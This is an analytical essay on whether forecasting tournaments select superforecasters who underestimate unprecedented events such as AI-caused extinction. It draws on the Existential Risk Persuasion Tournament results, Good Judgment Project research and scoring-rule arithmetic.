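# Are superforecasters biased toward the status quo on unprecedented AI events?

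## The superforecasters' low estimates and the argument against them

Superforecasters are people whom the organisers of a forecasting tournament have ranked in its top group for accuracy. The first ones earned the name between 2011 and 2015, on questions about elections, prices and protests that mostly had an answer within a year or two. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to found, asked 89 superforecasters to look much further ahead and estimate the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction by 2100. Their median estimate was 0.38%, compared with 3% among AI experts in the same study.

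The eightfold gap between the superforecasters' and experts' estimates matters to anyone who has to estimate the risk. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with FRI's research director, describes how Matt Clancy tried to work out whether the returns to science outweigh its dangers and got very different results depending on which group's forecasts he used.

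People who distrust the lower figure argue that contests built from short-term questions may reward forecasters who expect the status quo to continue, because over short periods it usually does. Those forecasters may then expect it to continue in cases where they shouldn't.

### Tournaments, base rates and scores

In a forecasting tournament, the organisers post questions that will have a definite answer by a fixed date. Participants give a probability for each, update it as news comes in, and are scored once the answer is known. The best-known series was run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. From 2011 to 2015 it paid research teams to compete at forecasting world events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited several thousand volunteers, tested and trained them, and combined their answers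 statistically. It won easily. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, it was 35% to 72% more accurate than any other team, and from the summer of 2013 it was the only team IARPA funded. The first superforecasters were roughly the top 2% of its volunteers, whom the project picked out each year and had work together in small groups.

They often start from a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. Taking the outside view means estimating from base rates before considering the details of the case. Karger demonstrated this to his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, by asking her for the chance that a given American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. He then told her that the figure for lightning is about one in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does and raised her estimate to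 one in 70,000. Karger said the answer is around one in 50,000.

The method needs a class of past cases, and choosing one can be the hard part. Nuño Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (November 2023), gives the example of someone about to found a company, who could look up the success rate of start-ups, of all new businesses, or of start-ups founded by friends. There is no reason to expect these rates to match. The alternative is the inside view, which splits the path to success into steps and gives each a probability. Human extinction from AI has no past cases to count. Karger grants this, saying that last year's lightning deaths are a fair guide to this year's but that nothing similar exists for AI.

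Organisers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave on question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to a president's resignation by December, 20% to a ceasefire and 70% to a rise in the price of gold, and only the gold price rises. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09, and their average is about 0.047. Someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens. (The Good Judgment Project counted the error on "no" as well as on "yes", which doubles every figure.)

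The score also gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. If an event's true chance is q, a forecaster who states p will on average score (p − q)² worse than one who states q. An estimate five points too low therefore worsens the expected score by as much as one five points too high.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock knew that forecasting tournaments were poorly suited to questions about extinction. In *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), published three months before the new study opened, he, Karger and Pavel Atanasov called tournaments "misaligned with the goal of producing actionable forecasts" in a field where the stakes are extreme and feedback on accuracy comes slowly. FRI went ahead partly because so few other estimates existed. Karger recalls that many people were citing the numbers of a single philosopher, Toby Ord, whose book *The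 Precipice* put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at 10%.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. (FRI's 2023 summary of the AI results reverses these two numbers, but its own table counts 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.) The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change, in universities, companies and think tanks. Everyone answered the core questions about catastrophe and extinction, and also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions on topics such as AI progress and spending.

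Participants first forecast independently. In the second stage, FRI put superforecasters and experts on separate teams to compare notes and revise their forecasts. It then merged the teams, so that each group had to respond to the other's arguments. In the final stage, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words in total, and FRI paid prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful.

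Karger says his team spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to human extinction. In the XPT, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction meant a human population below 5,000. For the AI questions, AI had to be the cause. If AI systems took permanent control but left everyone alive, that would count as neither, although many people who worry about AI would call it an existential catastrophe.

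FRI set money aside to reward accuracy on the short-term questions in 2024 and 2030. Because participants could not collect a reward in 2100, FRI paid them on the distant questions for predicting other participants' answers, a method known as reciprocal scoring, and asked separately for their own beliefs. The headline figures are those beliefs, and FRI offered no payment for their accuracy. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

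The medians for AI, as Hadshar gives them, were these:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction (population under 5,000) | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction (population under 5,000) | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe (over 10% of humans dead within five years) | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
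| Catastrophe (over 10% of humans dead within five years) | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The famous 3% is the middle answer of 29 people. It is also the point at which the two groups come closest on extinction. For 2030 the experts' figure is 200 times the superforecasters' one in a million; for 2050 it is about 37 times as high, and for 2100 about eight. A good part of the disagreement is therefore about timing. Superforecasters placed more than nine-tenths of the century's extinction risk after 2050, the AI experts a little under two-thirds. (Medians do not strictly subtract, so these shares are rough.)

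The gap was not limited to AI. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction through nuclear war by 2100 at 0.07%, while nuclear experts put it at 0.5%, about seven times as high. On extinction from natural causes such as asteroid strikes, the two groups gave almost the same answer, around 0.004%. Karger found this one of the most telling results, since it rules out the idea that experts exaggerate every danger. Asteroid strikes have a record of millions of years that anyone can use to estimate a base rate. The groups disagreed where there was no such record, which fits the suspicion that superforecasters lean toward no change when they have no past cases to count. It fits equally well with the suspicion that people who already fear AI or nuclear war are the ones who make a career of studying it.

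Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They argue that this happened because people look for evidence to confirm what they think when the risk of an embarrassing result is far off. Their example comes from the worried side, where the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones.

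### The selection argument

The case against the superforecasters' figure runs through five links, and the conclusion needs all of them.

1. Organisers selected superforecasters on short questions, mostly ones that resolved within a year or two.
2. Status quo outcomes, in which the state of affairs that a question describes does not change before the deadline, dominate such questions.
3. Selection and practice therefore favour people who expect little change.
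4. Those people carry the habit over to questions about AI.
5. The habit lowers their estimates of extinction from AI independently of the evidence.

Sempere, who forecasts with a group called Samotsvety, made most of this argument early and briefly in his November 2023 essay. He wrote that "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule to learn for short-term predictions but might be a bad one for longer-term outcomes. He compared this to the saying that people overestimate what they can do in a week and underestimate what they can do in ten years.

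Nobody disputes that superforecasters earned their record on short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (July 2023) describes them as having been accurate "over short time horizons", by which FRI means up to two years.

Short-term questions mostly end with nothing changed, largely because of arithmetic. An event with a 1% chance of happening each year is very unlikely to happen in any single year, but has about a 54% chance of happening at least once in the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. A no-change forecast, a mechanical benchmark that predicts every quantity or situation will stay as it is, can therefore be very hard to beat over a short period. Individual XPT participants failed to beat one on the 38 questions that had resolved by the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest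 existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025).

Status quo bias means giving change a lower probability than the evidence supports, so a forecaster can usually expect no change without being biased. For example, a forecaster who gives 5% to each of a hundred possible changes, of which five occur, shows no bias. The Brier score penalizes estimates that are too low as much as estimates that are equally too high, so over enough questions it favours the forecaster who has the frequency right. But Sempere observes that with a rare disaster, such as a pandemic with a 2% chance, people who said roughly zero will have the better record until the disaster happens. Selecting forecasters by score could therefore let through, or even favour, people who are right about ordinary politics but too low on rare upheavals. Whether it did depends on what the tournaments asked and how many upheavals they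 happened to contain.

Sempere thinks the habit might carry over to AI forecasts, mostly for reasons to do with feedback. Forecasters can't predict, check and improve on questions that take decades to resolve. They may also pick up intuitions that they can see are useful but can't trace to a source, which makes it hard to know when to drop them. He adds that recent decades have been a period of comparative technological stagnation, and that forecasters may have adapted to it much as start-ups adapted to low interest rates. He presents all this as a possibility and offers no data to support it.

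FRI's own staff have made similar points. Karger told Rodriguez that superforecasters had shown their accuracy in "regular times", and that someone who thinks AI is now changing too fast for outsiders to follow might reasonably defer to the people at the frontier. The plainest statement is in the 2023 summary that FRI wrote with Hadshar. FRI and Hadshar credit superforecasters with a history of accurate forecasts and perhaps less groupthink than the experts, but concede that there is only "limited evidence" that they do as well in technical fields such as AI, on questions about the distant future, or on "out-of-distribution events" (events unlike those on which a forecaster has a record). In their journal article, Karger and colleagues also acknowledge limits on what even skilled forecasters can do with "rare or unprecedented events".

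Critics sometimes treat that caveat as an admission of their point, but it does not go that far. If accuracy on elections does not carry over to AI, the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate deserves less trust, but it could be either too high or too low. The selection argument needs a stronger and rather odd claim: that superforecasters lose their skill when they turn to AI but keep their habit of expecting less change than the headlines suggest. This may well be true, since that habit is easy to apply to a new subject and detailed knowledge of Balkan coalitions is not. Still, it is a claim about how particular people reasoned, and FRI's caveat contains no evidence for it.

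The last step in the argument is the hardest to establish, because a low estimate looks the same whether it comes from habit or from reasons. Superforecasters expected AI to advance. Their median date for an advanced AI system, defined by many capabilities, was 2060, compared with 2046 for the experts. If a preference for the status quo lowered their extinction estimates, it mostly did so by lowering the chance they gave that advanced AI, once built, would kill nearly everyone. A low estimate of that chance would be a judgement on the evidence about AI if the forecaster had considered the ways AI could kill billions of people and found them implausible, but not if they had relied on the fact that humanity has always survived so far.

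Good short-range forecasters also do not all give low estimates. Sempere notes that Samotsvety was "relatively bullish" on transformative change from AI, while the superforecasters FRI recruited were more bearish. He attributes this difference to which good forecasters were sampled. If he is right, success on short-range questions does not by itself lead to a low estimate, and the 0.38% estimate must partly reflect who took part and what they already believed about AI.

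## How superforecasters are chosen and which habits win tournaments

### The yearly cut

The Good Judgment Project ran for four seasons of about nine months, each with at least 100 questions. At the end of each season, it ranked its volunteers by Brier score to find the top 2%. Volunteers chose which questions to answer. Anyone who skipped a question received the typical score of the others in their group, so volunteers had reason to answer only when they expected to beat that score. Winning therefore depended partly on other volunteers' mistakes.

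Most questions closed within months. The 481 analysed in *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) had a median duration of 81 days. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend much the same procedure to any organiser with enough money: start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%.

Recruitment continued after IARPA's tournament ended in 2015. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, who had led the project together, founded Good Judgment Inc. It runs a public website, Good Judgment Open, and invites a few of the site's most accurate users each year to become superforecasters. The site compares each user with the crowd, so newer recruits were selected in a similar way to the original superforecasters.

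Luck can put someone in the top 2% for one season. If luck were the main reason superforecasters ranked that high, their scores would have fallen back toward the average the following year. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) found no such decline two years in a row. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Across all forecasters, accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next.

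Superforecasters stayed among the top forecasters partly because promotion gave them better teammates. To avoid this effect, Atanasov and colleagues studied 515 people who forecast alone and left out superforecasters' results from after their promotion. They randomly split each person's questions in half and found a correlation of 0.75 between the scores on the two halves.

Something about these forecasters was stable, but it could have been a fixed tendency to predict no change rather than insight. If most questions end with nothing changed every season, that tendency will also produce steady scores.

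### How often nothing changed

IARPA looked for questions about events with between a 10% and a 90% chance of happening, because it considered more or less likely events too easy to forecast, according to *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017). For example, it asked whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011.

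Most questions ended in no change. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) took the project's yes-or-no questions that stayed open for up to 180 days and recoded them so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. One question, from September 2011, was whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of the year. It did not, so the answer was "no". They estimate that change happened on about 19% of the questions, with an uncertainty interval of roughly 14% to 25%. Either IARPA mostly picked events from the lower part of its range, or its staff expected more change than occurred.

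With a record like that, it might seem enough to bet on the status quo every time. Suppose that 80% of questions end in no change, and compare five forecasters:

| Stated chance of no change | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 100% on every question | 0.20 |
| 60% on every question | 0.20 |
| 80% on every question | 0.16 |
| 95% on three-quarters of questions and 35% on the rest, both correct | 0.0925 |
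| 98% on the same three-quarters and 50% on the rest | 0.099 |

Someone who always gives a 100% chance of no change loses a full point on a fifth of the questions, which averages 0.2. Someone who always says 80% loses 0.04 when nothing changes and 0.64 when something does, which averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. The forecaster in the fourth row can tell two kinds of question apart. Nothing changes on 95% of the first kind, which makes up three quarters of the questions, and on 35% of the second, so the overall rate is still 80%. A forecaster who correctly states a chance of q has an expected score of q(1 − q), so this one averages 0.75 × 0.0475 + 0.25 × 0.2275 = 0.0925.

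Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. In the example, it helps far more than knowing how often things change in general.

Satopää and colleagues compared superforecasters with other volunteers on 140 questions, about 20% of which ended in change. Thirty days before the outcome, the average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.19 for untrained volunteers working alone, 0.14 for trained volunteers in ordinary teams, and 0.08 for superforecasters. Someone who gave every question an 80% chance of no change would have scored about 0.16, beating the average untrained volunteer. Someone who gave every question a 100% chance of no change would have scored about 0.20, nearly tying with the average untrained volunteer, but neither strategy would have come close to the superforecasters.

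Ordinary volunteers also did badly when they were absolutely certain. Moore and colleagues found that the volunteers' 100% forecasts came true only 84% of the time, while forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time.

The fifth forecaster in the table sorts the questions as well as the fourth but leans toward no change, giving change an average chance of 14% when the true rate is 20%. This lean worsens the Brier score by only 0.006. Over a season of 100 unrelated questions, the leaning forecaster would finish ahead of the unbiased one about one time in five by luck. Ranking by Brier score therefore favors forecasters who discriminate well, but it does little to screen out those among them who lean moderately in either direction.

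### Bias, information and noise

Satopää and colleagues built a model to test for such a lean. It separates three sources of error: lack of information, bias and noise. They illustrate these with a fair coin tossed twice, where the forecaster has to give the chance of two heads. The base rate is 25%, but a forecaster who sees the first toss should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads, so those forecasts vary because of information. A forecaster who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time is biased and will give answers that are too high on average. Noise occurs when a forecaster mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one, so the forecasts still swing between 0% and 50% but have no connection with the outcome.

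The model sums up all the evidence about an event in one normally distributed number, Z\*, with a variance of 1. The event happens if Z\* is above zero. The forecaster works from an imperfect reading of that number, Z. The three quantities are then:

- Bias: μ = E[Z] − E[Z\*]
- Information: γ = Cov(Z, Z\*)
- Noise: δ = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z\*)

A forecaster who is unaware of any bias or noise states the probability Φ(Z / √(1 − γ)), where Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a probability. Since "yes" means change, a forecaster with a positive bias expects too much change. The average forecast in a group is Φ((μ\* + μ) / √(1 + δ)), where μ\* is the mean of Z\* and equals −0.84 when change happens 20% of the time.

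The table below shows the estimates for 30 days before the outcome. The last column is the result of putting them into the formula for the average forecast.

| Group | Bias | Information | Noise | Average chance given to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | +0.36 | 0.32 | 1.02 | 37% |
| Trained teams | +0.22 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 31% |
| Superforecasters | −0.09 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 21% |

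Ordinary volunteers expected far too much change, while superforecasters expected about the right amount. The critics are therefore correct that the tournament favoured people who expected less change than their peers, but it did so because their peers overestimated change. The evidence does not show that the winners underestimated it.

Smaller bias was also only part of the superforecasters' advantage. Satopää and colleagues calculated how much each component improved on the trained teams' Brier score. Lower noise was worth 16.9% of that score, smaller bias 10.0% and better information 6.4%. That makes about half of the advantage steadiness, three-tenths smaller bias and a fifth better information. The proportions are almost the same in the comparison with untrained individuals. (The three components interact, so the calculation averages over every order in which one could change them.)

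Earlier work from the same group had described superforecasters as people who pick up subtle clues that others miss. The model suggests that their accuracy came more from keeping random error out of their judgements. This is a real skill, but it offers limited reassurance about their forecasts of extinction from AI, since a forecaster can be consistent and still give probabilities that are too low.

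The bias estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to +0.13. At the lower end, superforecasters would have given change an average chance of about 16% instead of 20%. A bias of that size would have lowered a forecast that should have been 3% to around 1%, and the central estimate of −0.09 would have lowered it to a little over 2%. Both are above the 0.38% that superforecasters gave in the XPT. The comparison is crude because it applies a bias measured on short political questions to a very different one. The model also uses a single bias for each group across all questions, so an average near zero could hide forecasts that were slightly too high for everyday changes and much too low for upheavals.

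Superforecasters did lean too far toward no change in roughly the last ten days before a question closed. Their average forecast fell below the true rate of change, and they became more biased than ordinary teams. Satopää and colleagues suspect that competition was the cause. A forecaster who believes an event has a 5% chance but says 0.5% improves their score by about 0.0025 if it does not happen and worsens it by almost 0.09 if it does. This hurts the score on average but helps it 19 times out of 20, so someone who badly wants to come first may do it.

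The motive for shaving small probabilities toward zero is unconfirmed. The gain is also far too small to carry an ordinary volunteer into the top 2%, since the Brier scores of trained teams and superforecasters differed by 0.06. However, it could settle the order among forecasters already near the top, and the project chose its superforecasters by rank. For the selection argument to hold, forecasters would have to keep this habit on questions with no near deadline. Brier scores are poorly suited to detecting the habit when the events are very rare.

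### Comparison classes and small updates

Of the habits superforecasters share, starting from a base rate seems the most likely to bias them toward the status quo, because a base rate records what usually happened. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a course that taught this habit. They randomly assigned volunteers to a control group or to less than an hour of training in how to look for comparison classes, average independent estimates, use statistical models where possible and watch for common biases. Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 12% better than the control group's in all four seasons.

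In the last season, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of ten principles they had used in a forecast. Only the use of comparison classes was associated with significantly better scores. Forecasts with that box ticked had an average score of 0.17, compared with 0.42 for all forecasts with any box ticked. This part of the study was not an experiment, and forecasters may have ticked the box mainly when a good comparison class was easy to find. Chang and colleagues found no significant link between accuracy and the box for wild cards, accidents and "black swans" (upheavals that almost nobody sees coming).

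Training in base rates barely changed people's bias, which should have fallen if the training made them expect less change. In the model of Satopää and colleagues, untrained individuals had a bias of +0.46 and trained ones +0.45, and almost all the benefit of training came from lower noise. Looking up a base rate seems to have given people a steadier starting point without making them much more sceptical of change. The training was randomly assigned, but it lasted only an hour, so it is a weak test of what years of practice might do.

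Superforecasters also tend to revise their forecasts often and by small amounts, which could look like reluctance to change their minds. To test whether this habit helps accuracy, Atanasov and colleagues measured how each of their 515 forecasters updated on a random half of the questions and used that to predict the person's accuracy on the other half. They repeated this with 50 different splits.

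Forecasters who updated in smaller steps or more often had lower predicted scores on the project's doubled scale. The typical forecaster moved by 20 percentage points at a time and had a predicted score of 0.36. The predicted score was 0.33 for a forecaster whose steps averaged 10 points and 0.39 for one whose steps averaged 31. It was also 0.33 for a forecaster who made 2.8 forecasts per question instead of 1.7.

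Once promoted, superforecasters made an average of 5.1 forecasts per question, compared with 2.0 among the 515, and changed them by an average of 11 points at a time, compared with 20. They therefore made about four revisions per question where the others made one. Their revisions added up to about twice as many points, although some would have cancelled out.

Atanasov and colleagues also looked at forecasters who re-entered the same number when they returned to a question. This behavior, the closest thing in the data to a habit of not updating, was associated with slightly worse accuracy. Small updates were associated with better accuracy, both on questions that ended in the status quo and on those that ended in change. If small updates were simply inertia, they should have reduced accuracy on the questions that ended in change.

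Part of the explanation is that people who made small updates were more accurate from their first forecast and had less to correct. Frequent updaters started no better than anyone else but improved as news came in. The researchers also recalculated the scores with larger revisions and found that making each one 20% to 30% larger would have improved the final forecasts by about 0.3%. The volunteers were therefore underreacting to news, but this barely affected their accuracy.

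All of this evidence comes from questions that lasted about three months. Kokotajlo argues that the habits are still likely to be useful in general, because the questions covered very different subjects and people who did well on some also did well on others. He accepts that the research does not directly show how predictable advanced AI is, or whether comparison classes work for forecasting it.

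### Where the habits come from

Tournaments may select people who already have winning habits, feedback may teach those habits, or forecasters may pick them up from the people they work with. The difference matters because Sempere's explanation of why forecasters might lean toward predicting no change relies mainly on feedback.

There is good evidence that tournaments select for habits forecasters already have. How often a person updated on one half of the questions correlated at 0.98 with how often they updated on the other half, and the correlation for the size of their updates was 0.79. Atanasov and colleagues found these patterns in people who worked alone, and any who later became superforecasters had not yet been promoted. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), a companion study from the project, describes the best forecasters as more open-minded and better at inductive reasoning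 and spotting patterns. The link with open-mindedness is uncertain, because neither Atanasov and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues found that it predicted accuracy after controlling for other traits.

These styles can change somewhat with training. Members of the research team report in Scientific American that forecasters who took the one-hour course later updated more often and in smaller steps than the control group.

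The evidence that feedback helps is weaker. Moore and colleagues studied calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, in 2,860 forecasters. People with three years in the tournament were no better calibrated than people with one, and calibration was good from the start. Chang and colleagues found no significant gain from taking part in an earlier season. In the second season, untrained newcomers and untrained veterans had the same average score, 0.39 on the doubled scale. In the third, the untrained veterans did slightly worse than the untrained newcomers.

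Some kinds of practice may still have helped. People who made more forecasts per question were more accurate, although they may have been more committed. Moore and colleagues left superforecasters, the people most likely to have studied their own results, out of their data. Sempere's mechanism could therefore have worked on superforecasters, although the ordinary volunteers, who received the same kind of feedback, show little sign of it.

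Among the influences on how much change people expect, community has the best experimental support. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to online teams of about 15, whose members could see and criticise each other's forecasts. Among trained volunteers, Satopää and colleagues estimated the bias toward change at +0.42 for individuals and +0.31 for teams, with a probability close to 1 that the difference is real. Teamwork was the only treatment that clearly reduced bias. It did so by lowering members' expectations of change, which had been too high. The experiment doesn't show that this effect would stop once those expectations were accurate.

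Nobody can separate the effect of working in elite teams from the effect of selection on superforecasters, whom Mellers and colleagues call "partly discovered and partly created". The project promoted its best forecasters and put them in elite teams at the same time, and it had no comparison group of equally good forecasters who kept working alone. Either effect could explain the drop in bias from +0.22 in trained teams to −0.09 among superforecasters.

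If superforecasters absorbed an expectation of little change from one another, taking the median of 88 of them would not remove it. Good forecasters from a different community might lean differently. Sempere's group, Samotsvety, has higher expectations of AI, which fits that idea, but its members may have taken AI seriously before they joined.

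## What accuracy scores can show about rare events

Sempere gives the example of a pandemic that arrives after 50 years on average. He expects that when it arrives, people who gave it a 2% chance each year will have a worse accuracy record than people who said roughly zero. Arithmetic can settle whether he is right and whether this scoring effect could have filled the group of superforecasters with people who dismiss rare events.

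### A disaster with a 2% chance

Suppose forecaster A correctly says 2% every year, while forecaster B says 0%. The first two rows of the table give their Brier scores. The other two rows use the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better on both. Since a forecast of 0% would get an infinite logarithmic score if the event occurred, B says 0.1% in the last row.

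| Score | Forecast | Year without disaster | Year with disaster | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | A: 2% | 0.0004 | 0.9604 | 0.0196 |
| Brier | B: 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.0200 |
| Logarithmic | A: 2% | 0.020 | 3.91 | 0.098 |
| Logarithmic | B: 0.1% | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.139 |

A's expected Brier score is only 0.0004 better than B's. B does better in every quiet year and so leads until a disaster happens, and there is a 36% chance that none happens in 50 years. When one does, A gains 0.0396 on B, which cancels the lead B builds over 99 quiet years. With one disaster in 50 years, A's total is 0.98 and B's is 1. Sempere is therefore right about the scores just before the disaster but usually wrong about them just after it, because B would still lead only if the first disaster took more than 100 years to arrive, which has a chance of about 13%.

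The logarithmic score penalizes B more heavily when a disaster happens. One disaster now outweighs about 156 quiet years, and A's expected lead is 0.041 (not directly comparable with 0.0004, because the two scores use different scales). But B still leads until a disaster happens, and the chance that B leads for 50 years is still 36%, because any sensible score rates the lower forecast as more accurate when the event doesn't occur.

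### How far this could tilt the selection

A tournament ranks people on all their answers, so a lead of 0.0004 matters only relative to the other differences in their scores. Suppose that average Brier scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, and that half the entrants think like A and half like B. Suppose also that every question in a season concerns an event with a 2% chance of happening, and that none of the events happens. The B-types would gain one-fiftieth of a standard deviation, and the top 2% of entrants would include about 51 B-types for every 49 A-types. If the events happened at that 2% rate, the A-types would have the same slight edge instead.

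The assumed spread of 0.02 is probably a bit small, which exaggerates the effect. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments in which 300 people answered 100 questions, with typical errors ranging evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. Those differences in ability alone give expected scores a standard deviation of about 0.027, and luck spreads the actual scores further. A forecaster with a typical error of 10 points beat one with a typical error of 15 only about three times in four, despite an expected lead of 0.0125 per question, which is about 30 times the gap between A and B.

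The intelligence agencies' tournament also tried to exclude such events by aiming for questions with probabilities between 10% and 90%. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) give the example of a question that would have been too easy, whether 100 million people would die in a nuclear war tomorrow.

The effect would be stronger only if the habit of dismissing rare events came with something that improves scores on ordinary questions, which is plausible. Untrained volunteers put the chance of change at an average of 37% on questions where change happened about 20% of the time. An error of that size worsens a score by at least 0.029 per question, about 70 times what B could gain from a season in which none of the 2% events happened. A tournament could have rightly rewarded people who were sceptical of change in general, and so selected people who also neglect rare disasters.

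A quiet period could also tilt the selection toward people who underestimate rare events. Suppose a fifth of a season's questions each have a 10% chance of "yes" because they all depend on whether a particular war breaks out. There is a 90% chance that it doesn't and they all resolve "no", compared with 12% for 20 unrelated questions with the same individual odds. People who said 0% would then finish 0.002 ahead of people who said 10%, enough to turn an even mix of the two into about 56 to 44 in the top 2%. If the war did break out, those who said 0% would finish 0.038 behind and almost vanish from the top group.

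Aldous found a similar pattern after making half the simulated contestants guess consistently too high and the other half too low. When outcomes happened to be lopsided, some biased contestants beat more accurate ones. The selection argument therefore depends more on how quiet the years from 2011 to 2015 were than on how any single rare event was scored.

### Scores barely notice alarmists either

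Someone who says 3% when the true chance is 0.01% exaggerates the risk by a factor of 300, which worsens their expected Brier score by about 0.0009 per question. Even in a tournament made up entirely of such questions, a top 2% that would otherwise be split evenly between people who exaggerate and people who get it right would shift only to about 53 to 47 in favour of those who get it right. Saying 0.01% when the true chance is 3% worsens the expected Brier score by the same amount. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty per question is about 0.03 for the exaggeration and 0.14 for the underestimate.

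The two XPT medians for extinction from AI, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts, are even closer together by this measure. If one is right, a forecaster who gives the other scores about 0.0007 worse on average. If the true probability is 3%, it would take roughly 450 independent questions of the same kind for the experts' figure to have a 95% chance of outscoring the superforecasters'. Nobody can ask 450 such questions about human extinction, although a tournament could ask that many about rarer kinds of coup, epidemic or industrial accident.

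In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments shouldn't rely on these forecasts at all, partly because accuracy scores are poor at detecting alarmist forecasters. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score. They conclude that systematic overestimation of tail risks (the risks of rare and extreme events) is "simply empirically undetectable".

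Those numbers are much too high for a tournament because they assume that F and G answer different questions. Most of the difference between their scores then comes from which events each was asked about. When both answer the same questions, most of that luck cancels out, and about 100,000 questions are enough under either score. Only one question in a hundred in this example is about an event with a true chance below 1%, so a test of only such questions would need about 1,000. That is more than twice as many as the intelligence agencies' tournament asked in four years, but a patient organiser could ask that many.

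There is some disagreement about which mistake the scores miss. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) says that current metrics do too little to penalise forecasters who ignore tail risks, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor say that scores are extremely sensitive to underestimation, citing the infinite logarithmic penalty for giving 0% to something that happens. Both can be right, since that penalty applies only if the event happens. The Good Judgment Project also ranked its volunteers by Brier score, which has a maximum penalty of one point per question on the scale used here.

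Narayanan and Kapoor add that an uncertain forecaster facing such a penalty should report the higher end of their range, which would mean that a logarithmic score pushes estimates of extinction up. However, the best report under either score is the average of what the forecaster believes. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should say 0.505%, the mean of the two. This may look like leaning toward the high end because it is about 50 times the lower figure and about half the upper one.

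### People who call the big event

If scores can't identify who is good at predicting rare events, choosing people who saw one coming may not solve the problem. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that this can pick out bad forecasters. They derive the result from a formal model and find the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in professional forecasts published in the Wall Street Journal. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, this happens because people who overreact to signals make more of the extreme predictions.

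Suppose there are 100 careful forecasters and 100 reckless ones in a market that crashes in 2% of years. The careful ones each predict one in ten crashes and almost never raise a false alarm. The reckless ones each predict a crash in 30% of years, whether or not one is coming. When a crash happens, 10 careful forecasters and 30 reckless ones will have predicted it, so three-quarters of those who were right had no ability to tell that it was coming. Someone could identify them by their false alarms, but only with a record of their past predictions.

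A correct extreme prediction is weak evidence of skill until it is compared with the same person's other extreme predictions. This weakens the case for trusting people over the superforecasters because they predicted an earlier shock that most forecasters missed. But the superforecasters could still be wrong, since someone who never predicts an upheaval will also look accurate in years without one.

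### The argument between Taleb and Tetlock

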